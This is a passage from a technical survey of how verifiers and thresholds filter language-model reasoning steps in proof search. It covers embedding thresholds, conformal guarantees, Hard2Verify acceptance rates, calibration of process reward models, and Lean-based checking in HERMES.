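Bostrom and colleagues valued precision over recall, so that a proof they counted would probably be real. At a threshold of 0.81, SCSearch reached about half of the true goals. They report that a slightly lower threshold gives the whole system about 80% recall at roughly 80% precision. Half the goals in this test were true and half came from other problems, so at the lower threshold the system also "proves" about 20% of the false goals. The step model is the same at both thresholds, so a more lenient definition of success can by itself raise coverage by nearly 30 points.

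No threshold can fully settle whether the goal has been reached, because people disagree about what counts. The three annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54), and some thought a statement entailed the goal where others wanted one more step.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Sprague and colleagues (2023) replaced the text-based version of deductive agreement with one based on embeddings. An embedding represents a sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program adds the embeddings of a step's two inputs and compares the sum with the embedding of the conclusion using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program discards the step.

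The program also keeps a running average of these similarities and drops a branch of the proof if too many of its steps score low. The filter can therefore catch a series of mediocre steps that might each pass on their own. The check needs no extra text generation, so it should take much less compute than the 2022 version. But Sprague and colleagues never compared the search with and without the check, so its effect on validity and coverage is unknown.

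The table gives the average similarity between a correct conclusion and different pairs of inputs for two embedding models, GPT-3 and SimCSE. In a half-wrong pair, one input is right and the other is a random statement.

| Embedding and dataset | Right pair | Half-wrong pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, EntailmentBank | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| SimCSE, EntailmentBank | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
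| SimCSE, Everyday Norms | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The threshold has to change with both the embedding and the subject. For SimCSE on school science, a threshold of 0.75 looks sensible because it falls between the averages for right and half-wrong pairs. The same threshold would accept a typical random pair with GPT-3 embeddings and reject a typical right pair with SimCSE on Everyday Norms.

High similarity does not establish that a conclusion follows, either. In one test, GPT-3 embeddings ranked sixteen pairs of statements by their similarity to "The store is closed." The pair that proves it, "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday," came tenth. In one higher-ranked pair, the store is near the speaker's house and the speaker prefers to shop on Saturdays. Any threshold low enough to accept the valid pair would also have accepted nine pairs that do not prove the conclusion.

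Scores can shift even from one problem to the next. Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, give two examples of a process reward model scoring solutions to arithmetic problems. In the first, a solution adds 175, 140 and 280 and gets 535 instead of 595. The wrong step scored 0.9615, while the correct steps before it scored 0.9621. In the second, about sharing 24 litres of water, a solution subtracts from the wrong quantity. That step scored 0.9208, the same as the correct step before it. The wrong sum in the first problem outscored every correct step in the second, so no single threshold could have kept the correct steps and removed both errors. Purohit and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a weakness, and the examples don't show how common it is.

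### Calibrating for a target error rate

If a raw score has no fixed meaning, the threshold can come from labelled examples instead. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers. In its simplest form, the procedure has four stages:

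1. Split each answer into separate claims and score the model's confidence in each claim.
2. Take n questions with known answers and mark the false claims. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if there is none. A threshold just above this would remove every false claim.
3. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate the user will tolerate, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a position k. The k-th score is the threshold.
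4. For a new question, remove every claim that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers have the scores 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.93. For an error rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.78. A new answer with claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40 keeps only the first two.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the nine old ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten possible positions among the nine corresponding scores. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than 0.78, and the procedure removes all the false claims. At least 80% of the filtered answers should therefore be entirely correct. Lowering the allowed error rate to 10% raises the threshold to 0.93, and lowering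 it to 5% requires at least 19 examples.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, because an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Poor scores rank some false claims near the top, so the threshold rises and the filter removes most of each answer.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The share of answers that were entirely correct rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore and from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions, two tests of factual knowledge. On the MATH competition problems, it rose from 75% to 95%. They report that the filtered answers kept most of their original claims.

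The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new one could be swapped without changing the statistics. Calibrating on school science and then filtering proofs about everyday norms would break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a system could meet a 90% target by answering 97.5% correctly on the easy four fifths of questions and only 60% on the hard ones. Answers count as correct by the standard of whoever labelled the calibration answers.

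### What the guarantee would mean for a proof search

Mohri and Hashimoto's proof does not require the output to shrink steadily as the threshold rises. Their theorem could therefore cover a step filter inside a search, where a stricter filter may lead to a completely different proof. Each calibration example would have to be a whole problem, because steps from one search depend on each other and the threshold affects which steps the model proposes next. For each problem, a researcher would run the search at many thresholds and find the lowest one at and above which it never returns an unsound proof. Returning no proof would count as correct.

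That last convention makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. The filtered search of 2022 solved 14 of 100 full EntailmentBank trees. If a system returned proofs for 14 of 100 problems and ten were unsound, it would still meet a 90% target, because the other 90 problems count as having no error. To ensure that 90% of the 14 returned proofs are sound, the error rate over all problems would have to be at most 1.4%, which requires at least 71 calibration problems. The target therefore has to account for coverage, which changes with the threshold.

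### Claims that rest on other claims

Removing claims one at a time works better for a list of facts than for a proof. If a filter deletes "Eruptions block sunlight" from the volcano proof, the remaining claims are all true, but the argument is missing the statement that connects the premises to the goal. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal approach to reasoning, where claims depend on one another. Its standard, coherent factuality, requires the surviving claims to hold together as an argument.

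The statistical part of the method can stay as it is, since Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works with any yes-or-no definition of correctness that an empty answer satisfies. But the stricter standard can remove more claims. Suppose each claim in a chain has an independent 80% chance of passing, and removing a claim also removes every claim that depends on it. A chain of four then keeps 59% of its claims on average, and a chain of eight keeps 42%. Filtering the claims separately would keep 80% at either length. A method that accounts for dependence can avoid some of this loss by keeping a doubtful claim when many good ones depend on it, but this risks keeping a false claim.

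Steps are also harder to score because they depend on earlier ones. A conclusion may follow from an earlier claim that is doubtful, as in the argument that grass and a cow are both living things because both are plants. A yes-or-no check has to treat the earlier claim as either established or absent. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) proposes a graded alternative, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), which gives each derived claim a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably the claims before it entail it. A low score marks a probable error.

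ARES estimates these scores by the Monte Carlo method, which averages a randomised calculation over many trials. For example, if an earlier claim has a score of 0.3, a program could include it in 30% of the trials and use an entailment model in every trial to check whether the new claim follows. A conclusion that depends entirely on the earlier claim would then score about 0.3 at most, even if the inference from it is flawless.

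If the trials behind such an average are independent and each gives a number between 0 and 1, 185 trials are enough to put the average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. In a ten-step chain, 300 trials per step are enough for all ten averages to be that accurate at once, again with 95% probability. This guarantee applies to the individual chain, whereas the conformal guarantee holds on average over many problems. But it limits only the sampling error. If the entailment model wrongly classifies a conclusion as entailed, more trials only estimate that wrong result more precisely. Choosing a threshold for the finished score still takes labelled examples.

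### Sending rejected steps to a stronger model

A strict threshold loses fewer solutions if something better replaces each rejected step. In several recent systems, a small, fast model writes the steps and a large model takes over when a step fails the check. These systems are meant to save time, and a stricter threshold makes them use more computation. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one. The small model drafts five steps ahead, and the large model writes its own version of each. The small model then judges whether the two versions mean the same thing. If its confidence in that verdict reaches a threshold γ, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the large model decides. If the draft step is rejected, the large model writes the step.

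The threshold here applies to confidence in a verdict, whether acceptance or rejection. The verdict concerns equivalence, not validity, so an error that both models make will pass. The table shows average results on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with speed relative to the large model alone.

| Who judges the steps | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.9% | 2.17× |
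| Both, γ = 0.8 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Both, γ = 0.9 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Both, γ = 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Large model only | 81.8% | 1.42× |
| No drafting, large model alone | 82.0% | 1.00× |

Accuracy rose with every increase in strictness, whereas switching on the 2022 filter reduced the number of problems solved. The largest gain relative to lost speed came from raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, which increased accuracy by nine points and reduced speed by only 8%. Sending every verdict to the large model added another 0.3 points and reduced speed by a further 15%. The right setting also depended on difficulty. The increase from 0.8 to 0.9 raised accuracy from 49% to 69% on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, but only from 90.6% to 92.4% on MATH500, a set of easier problems.

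Liu and He attribute the result to the small model being well calibrated when it judges steps, but their figures give this limited support. When the small model was at least 90% confident, it agreed with the large model 81% of the time, so it was overconfident. For a second small model, from the Qwen family, they report 87% agreement on the confident verdicts, which made up 85% of all verdicts, and 71% agreement overall. These percentages can't all describe the same set of verdicts, because agreement on the confident ones alone would account for 74% of the total, more than the reported 71%. The threshold of 0.9 works in the experiment, but it doesn't correspond to a 10% error rate.

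A stricter threshold doesn't make up for a scoring method that judges steps poorly. Liu and He also tested SpecReason, an earlier system in which the large model rates each drafted step and accepts those that reach a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 improved accuracy from 64.8% to 76.5%. But at 9 the system rejected so many steps that it ran slightly slower than the large model alone, and it was still more than five points less accurate. A third method accepted a drafted step if its embedding was close enough to that of the large model's version. Raising that threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 78.2% to 81.0% but cut the speed-up from 1.39× to 1.24×.

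The threshold seems to have little effect on accuracy in SpecGuard, a system built by Purohit and colleagues. SpecGuard scores each drafted step on how confident the model was in the step's least likely token (a word or part of a word) and how strongly the step draws on the question and earlier steps. A large model replaces the steps that score too low. Across thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy varied by only 1.5 to 2.3 points on each of four mathematics benchmarks. On all four, accuracy was lower at 0.8 than at either 0.7 or 0.9, so it did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold. The comparison gives no running times, so it doesn't show how much the stricter settings slow the system down.

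Differences this small can still decide which method comes out ahead. The main results use a threshold of 0.7, the best of the four settings on every benchmark, and the sweep ran on those same benchmarks. At 0.7, SpecGuard beats a majority vote among the large model's own answers by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but at 0.8 it loses to that vote on all four benchmarks. Choosing the threshold on one set of problems and reporting results on another would remove the advantage of tuning on the reported benchmarks.

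Purohit and colleagues also offer a guarantee, but it does not hold in general. They state that all accepted steps in a chain of T steps are correct with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᵀ (1 − δ)ᶜ

where ε is the chance of rejecting a correct step, δ the chance of accepting an incorrect one, and c the number of times the large model takes over. The formula leaves out how often the small model is wrong. Suppose every step it drafts is wrong and the check accepts half of them. Over ten steps, the large model takes over about five times, and the formula promises at least a 3% chance that no error gets through. The true chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The proof treats a high acceptance rate for correct steps as if it made the accepted steps correct, but that also depends on what the small model proposes.

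## How well verifiers judge steps that experts have labelled

The proof-search experiments did not measure the valid-step acceptance rate r and the false acceptance rate f separately. Researchers can measure both rates without running a proof search. They collect model-written solutions, experts mark each step valid or invalid, and a verifier judges the same steps.

### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions, nearly half of them from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions without tools. Removing the badly formatted ones left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Most of the problems require a proof, so a verifier needs more than the final answer to do well.

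Hard2Verify labels every step of a solution, whereas ProcessBench, the 2024 dataset it builds on, labels only the first error. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to problems with short answers. For Hard2Verify, 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution. Three rounds of review followed.

The annotators counted a step as valid only if its calculations were right, it followed from earlier correct steps, and any theorem it cited applied. They accepted a claim that a second case "follows similarly" only if the same argument worked for that case. They also marked a step as invalid if it relied on an invalid step. In an example from their instructions, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are invalid, although 3 + 5 does equal 8.

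*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), by contrast, calls the correctness of individual steps after an error ill-defined, and labels the solution up to each point instead. The choice of label matters because a filter usually takes a step's inputs as given, so it should accept the second addition.

The annotators judged 58% of the steps valid, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were valid throughout. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were valid, but it produced only 4 fully valid solutions out of 72.

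Verifiers judge each step, judge whole solutions (accepting one only if they accept all its steps), and locate the first error. The table gives the step acceptance rates for 11 of the 29 verifiers.

| Verifier | Type | Valid steps accepted (r) | Invalid steps accepted (f) | r/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 94.4% | 21.3% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 88.1% | 21.4% | 4.1 |
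| Claude Sonnet 4 | Proprietary | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 94.5% | 38.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 97.4% | 52.3% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 90.3% | 52.4% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 98.4% | 89.9% | 1.1 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Process reward model | 80.0% | 51.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 89.5% | 77.9% | 1.1 |
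| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 51.6% | 74.5% | 0.7 |

Among the general models, r varies by only ten points, while f ranges from 21% to 90%. The weak models accept almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B has the highest r in the table but is nearly useless as a filter. Many of the errors that verifiers miss are gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The annotators caught this, but an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step.

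Some process reward models also reject too much valid reasoning. Skywork-PRM-7B rejects nearly half of the valid steps while accepting three quarters of the invalid ones, so filtering with it would lower step validity. It accepts only 18% of fully valid solutions, and UniversalPRM-7B accepts 28%. These rates depend on the threshold that turns a score into a verdict. They are also less certain than the others, because the whole-solution percentages are consistent with samples of only 90 to 100 solutions, with 17 or 18 fully valid.

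### Whole solutions and first errors

GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 valid solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were valid, compared with 21% of all solutions. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41 valid solutions and 132 flawed ones, so only 24% of the solutions it accepted were valid.

The first error matters most for a step filter, since later steps may be invalid only because of it. When GPT-5 labelled every step, its first rejection was the first faulty step in 107 of the 158 flawed solutions. It rejected nothing in 10, and its first rejection came too early or too late in the other 41. It therefore accepted between 6% and 32% of first errors. The overall f of 21% falls within that range, but a verifier that recognises one error can get credit for rejecting a long run of steps after it.

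### The same verifier with different generators

Under the odds formula, a filter's effect depends on the share of proposed steps that are valid. The next table applies the measured rates of GPT-5 and the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to three hypothetical generators.

| Proposed steps that are valid | GPT-5: validity after filtering | GPT-5: discarded steps that were valid | Qwen PRM: validity after filtering | Qwen PRM: discarded steps that were valid |
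|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 39% | 91% | 81% |
| 60% | 87% | 10% | 63% | 42% |
| 30% | 66% | 3% | 33% | 17% |

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 steps, of which 900 are valid. At the rates in the first row, GPT-5 accepts about 849 valid steps and 21 invalid ones, so 98% of the accepted steps are valid. If only 300 of the 1,000 are valid, it accepts about 283 valid steps and 149 invalid ones. GPT-5 accepts the same share of valid steps and the same share of invalid steps in both cases, but in the second about a third of the accepted steps are invalid. If errors are independent, a proof built from four accepted steps is sound 91% of the time with the first generator and 18% with the second.

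Filtering nevertheless improves the weakest generator most, by 36 points compared with 8 for the strongest. It also loses fewer valid steps there, because nearly every step it discards is invalid. When the Qwen model filters the strong generator's steps, it discards about four valid steps for every invalid one and raises validity by one point.

Reaching 99% validity would require a much lower f. With r at 94%, f would have to be below about 9% for the best generator, 1.4% for the middle one and 0.4% for the worst.

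These calculations treat r and f as fixed for each verifier, but both vary with the model that wrote the solution. Gemini accepted 93% of the valid steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. The three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers, and all three caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, most easily. A stronger generator may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to catch. If GPT-5's f rose to 40% on the best generator's steps, validity after filtering would be 95.5% instead of 97.6%.

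### Verifiers from 2026

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests four newer models on Hard2Verify's whole-solution task. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1% and Claude Opus 5 81.0%. GPT-5 scored 89.7% in the original test.

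These scores show no progress, but they don't establish that verifiers have got worse either, because the prompts differed and, with only 42 valid solutions, each score has a margin of error of about six points. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how a model would perform as a filter. A model that scores 86% could accept 97% of valid solutions and 25% of flawed ones, a ratio of about 4, or 80% and 8%, a ratio of 10.

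ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers from small specialised ones. Its main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured scores of 84.5 to 84.9 for the three Claude models and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on human step labels reached 83.0. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which once led ProcessBench with 78.3, scored only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

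The best source of separate acceptance rates for recent models is a test of whole proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and graduate mathematics. The experts distinguished fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% |
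| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b accept most invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 accepts far fewer, but it also rejects a fifth of the valid ones. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that it had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure falls to 55% when counting only rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts'.

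### Asking the verifier again

Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 held-out proofs, this lowered the false acceptance rate from 23% to 15% and the acceptance rate for valid proofs from 81% to 79%. If the runs had been independent, almost no invalid proofs and only about 19% of the valid ones would have passed. The verifier evidently made most of the same mistakes in every run.

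Pandit and colleagues got a similar result with a majority vote. Combining up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B barely improved its step-level score, but letting the model reason for longer raised it from 60 to 71.

Changing how the proof is presented to the verifier may help more. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as short modules that state their own premises and conclusions, then check each module separately. They compared this with direct judging on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini for both and rejecting any step that at least one of eight runs rejected. Both methods caught about 90% of the invalid steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer valid steps per proof.

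### Process reward models that score too high

A verifier's score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 succeed. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this for process reward models. They had the generator finish each partial solution many times and compared the share of correct final answers with the score. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker generators and harder problems. The experiment measured the chance of reaching a correct answer rather than step validity, but a threshold on an inflated score will be too lenient for either.

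Inflated scores also make a system stop sampling too soon. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes log(0.05)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. A system that uses a score of 0.5 as p would make five attempts. If the true probability is 0.2, it needs 14, and five attempts have only a 67% chance of producing at least one success.

A change of generator can make a verifier's scores miscalibrated even if the verifier distinguishes valid from invalid steps as well as before. Suppose that when 60% of proposed steps are valid, a step scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being valid. If only 30% of a new generator's steps are valid, and the scores of valid steps and of invalid steps are distributed as before, the odds that a step with a given score is valid fall by a factor of 3.5. A step scored 0.8 then has a 53% chance of being valid.

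In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) observed this kind of overconfidence in a model that judges final answers. They calibrated the model on 1,024 labelled answers from other generators. On problems that their own generator mostly failed, the model gave the answers an average score of 0.28, but only 17% were correct.

Several groups have tried to correct the scores:

- Park and colleagues retrained the last layer of a process reward model to predict a range, so that a system can act on a cautious lower estimate.
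- Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate such a range by another statistical method. It improved calibration substantially for models that already ranked solutions reliably.
- *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adds a second output that indicates how far to trust the score.

Better calibration makes a threshold easier to choose but does not necessarily improve the filter. If a correction lowers all scores without changing their order, the trade-off between r and f stays the same. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an error measure that counts only overestimates, the errors that let invalid steps through.

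### Where experts disagree

Errors in the labels limit how well a verifier can reliably score. If 5% of Hard2Verify's labels were wrong at random, a perfect verifier would appear to accept about 7% of the invalid steps, and its r/f would be about 14. The test could not then be used to show that a filter is good enough for 99% validity with the weaker generators.

Experts disagree about research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues started from referee reports on 39 solutions by four AI systems. They dropped one system's error-filled solutions, then kept only those that every referee considered either seriously flawed or essentially flawless, which left 16. If each system contributed about ten solutions, the second rule removed nearly half of the other three systems' solutions.

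Experts may also share assumptions that are not written in the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a problem where specialists assume that a certain group is linear because their field treats such groups that way. A verifier that marked this assumption as unjustified would be wrong by the specialists' standard, though a reader from another field might also want a justification.

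Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a test of 200 proofs in which a model wrote each step both in English and in the formal language Lean, and the Lean checker determined the labels. The four commercial models matched these labels at every step in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and all four mislabelled at least one step in each of the same 26 proofs. However, some steps fail in Lean even though the mathematics is sound, so some of the labels may be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled as mathematical errors, from the two most common types, it judged 26 of those steps correct and adequately justified.

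### From labelled steps to a search

In Hard2Verify, each model wrote one solution per problem, and no verifier influenced the steps. A verifier's false acceptance rate may be higher in a search that favours high scores, such as Yu and colleagues' beam search, than on labelled steps.

Kong and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much the choice of proofs can matter. They kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, and gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of the invalid ones, compared with 20% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify. The mathematics and the prompts also differed, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

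Accuracy on steps also does not determine coverage. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of valid steps, and the solutions average 9.3 steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept about 58% of fully valid solutions of that length, but it accepted 86% of all fully valid solutions. Valid solutions may be shorter than average, but they would have to average fewer than three steps to explain the difference, so the wrong rejections probably cluster in a few solutions. GPT-5 rejected six valid solutions. A search might still solve those problems, depending on what else the generator would propose, but the labels do not include that information.

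## Filtering in working proof systems, formal and informal

In a working system, unlike in the tests on labelled steps, the verifier's verdicts determine what the system does next. A wrong rejection does much less harm if the system can repair the rejected step, or carry on without a verdict, than if it deletes the step.

### Checking English steps in Lean

Lean never accepts an invalid proof written in its own formal language. Most models reason in English, though, and someone or something has to translate a step before Lean can check it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, built this translation into a model's ordinary chain of reasoning. Their system works as follows:

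1. The reasoning model writes a step in English and, if the step matters to the solution, calls the checker.
2. A second model translates the step into Lean. The translation has to compile. The program then turns it back into English, and a language model judges whether the two English versions agree. The system makes up to four attempts.
3. A third model tries to prove the Lean statement and, in parallel, its negation, with up to four attempts at each.
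4. The reasoning model receives one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or "verification failure."

The program stores correct steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as assumptions when it translates a later step. The model must revise incorrect steps. Verification of a step fails when the system finds no acceptable translation, or finds neither a proof nor a disproof. HERMES does not treat such a step as false, and the model may continue from it with caution.

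This third verdict prevents the loss of many chains. HERMES proved 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on the 2025 AIME. The model called the checker about 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME. If every unproved step had ended its chain, and failures were independent, only about 46% of MATH-500 chains and 6% of AIME chains would have survived. However, about a quarter of the translated AIME steps remain unproved, and any errors among the undecided ones can stay in the chain.

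Undecided steps cluster by subject. Ospanov and colleagues examined 50 proved and 50 undecided steps from MATH-500, and found that geometry accounted for 1 of the proved steps and 16 of the undecided ones. Lean's mathematical library has more than 56,000 entries for algebra and about 5,800 for geometry, so the prover has fewer geometry results to use. A filter that deleted undecided steps would keep rejecting geometry steps, and resampling would help little.

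### How translation lets errors through

Human experts judged 86% of the MATH-500 translations and 80% of the AIME translations faithful to the original English step. A proof of an unfaithful translation does not establish the original step. The audit covered both proved and undecided steps, and the paper gives no separate figure for the proved ones, so the share of proved steps with an unfaithful translation is unknown.

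One of the paper's sample translations contains an error of this kind. The English step is about the last digit of a tower of powers of 24 and uses the pattern that 24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even. The Lean version assumes this for every even natural number, which in Lean includes zero. Since 24⁰ is 1, the assumption is false, and any conclusion follows from a false assumption. Lean would also accept a proof that the number ends in 7. The step's actual conclusion is true, so the error did no harm here.

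A translation also has to choose definitions, and the verdict on an English sentence can depend on that choice. Ospanov and colleagues give an example in which HERMES steers a model away from trying to prove that arctan x equals arccot(1/x) for negative x. The equation is false if arccot takes values between 0 and π, but true if it takes values between −π/2 and π/2, the other common convention.

The risk of mistranslation varies with the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on conjectures about integer sequences, rates it as relatively low there because the statements involve little more than integers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects rest on long chains of library definitions, any of which may differ from what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, includes easier variants of its problems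 partly for this reason. If a prover disproves a special case known to be true, some definition is probably wrong.

### What HERMES gained and what it cost

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reasoning model. CollegeMath contains university-level problems, and HARDMath2 contains graduate problems in applied mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
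|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 95.8 | 50.0 | 79.8 | 25.6 |
| Vote over five attempts | 97.6 | 60.0 | 80.8 | 26.1 |
| Best of five, chosen by a reward model | 97.4 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 30.8 |
| HERMES, one attempt | 98.4 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 33.6 |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain there is six problems. The gain held up over five repeated runs, in which the average score rose from 49.3% to 74.7%. These scores measure final answers, and the paper does not report how many steps in the finished solutions were valid.

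HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as one unchecked attempt, and between a sixth and a quarter as many as the methods that choose among five attempts. Its estimated total computation, including the translator and the prover, was close to that of a single attempt. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the reasoning model, two of the methods that choose the best attempt outperformed HERMES when choosing among 20 or more, but they used about 28 times as many tokens.

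A weak translator can cancel the benefit of checking. On HARDMath2, with the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy was between 15% and 17% when the system made only one attempt at each translation, however many attempts the prover had. With four translation attempts and four proof attempts, it was 30.3%. The unchecked model's accuracy was about 23%, based on the paper's counts of solved problems by topic. With a single translation attempt, checking therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, even though HERMES never deletes an undecided step. Ospanov and colleagues do not explain why, but repeated failure messages may distract the model or use up its 8,192-token limit.

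### Passing every step of a chain

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule outside mathematics, passing a chain of reasoning only if every step ends up supported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step of the finished chain into first-order logic, and an automatic solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, the model may supply a missing premise from the source text or from common sense. A language model can then judge whether these premises are acceptable.

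| Dataset | All chains with the right answer | Chains that pass | Passing chains with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

The last column, which Feng and colleagues call precision, measures right answers rather than valid steps. The table can still be used to estimate how often the filter accepts chains with right answers and chains with wrong ones. On ProofWriter, about 56% of chains with right answers pass, compared with 11% of those with wrong answers, a ratio of about 5. On SARA, the figures are 17% and 10%. On BioASQ, they are 26% and 21%, so the filter discards about three quarters of the right answers and barely separates right from wrong. Some of those discarded chains may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, in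 which case the filter was correct to reject them.

When the researchers switched off premise generation, the share of chains that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People leave a great deal unstated, and a solver can't fill it in. But a model that can add premises can also add a false one to make a bad step pass. The language model that judged the common-sense premises rated 84% to 93% of them acceptable, depending on the dataset.

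VeriCoT's formulas can also lose part of a sentence's meaning. In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. This supports the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." If the step had instead put Charlie at no more than 15, the solver could report it as unsupported but not as a contradiction, because the premise sets only an upper limit, and being at most 18 is compatible with being at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would report a contradiction, but that would require a lower limit on Charlie's age.

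### A filter that raises the number of proofs

In the systems described so far, formal checking tests whether a step is valid. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents RECENT-PROVER, which also filters out steps that are valid but unhelpful. The system writes proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq that engineers use to verify software. A proof in Rocq is a series of commands, called tactics, which turn the current goal into simpler goals until none are left. Rocq rejects illegal tactics but accepts a legal tactic that leaves an unprovable goal.

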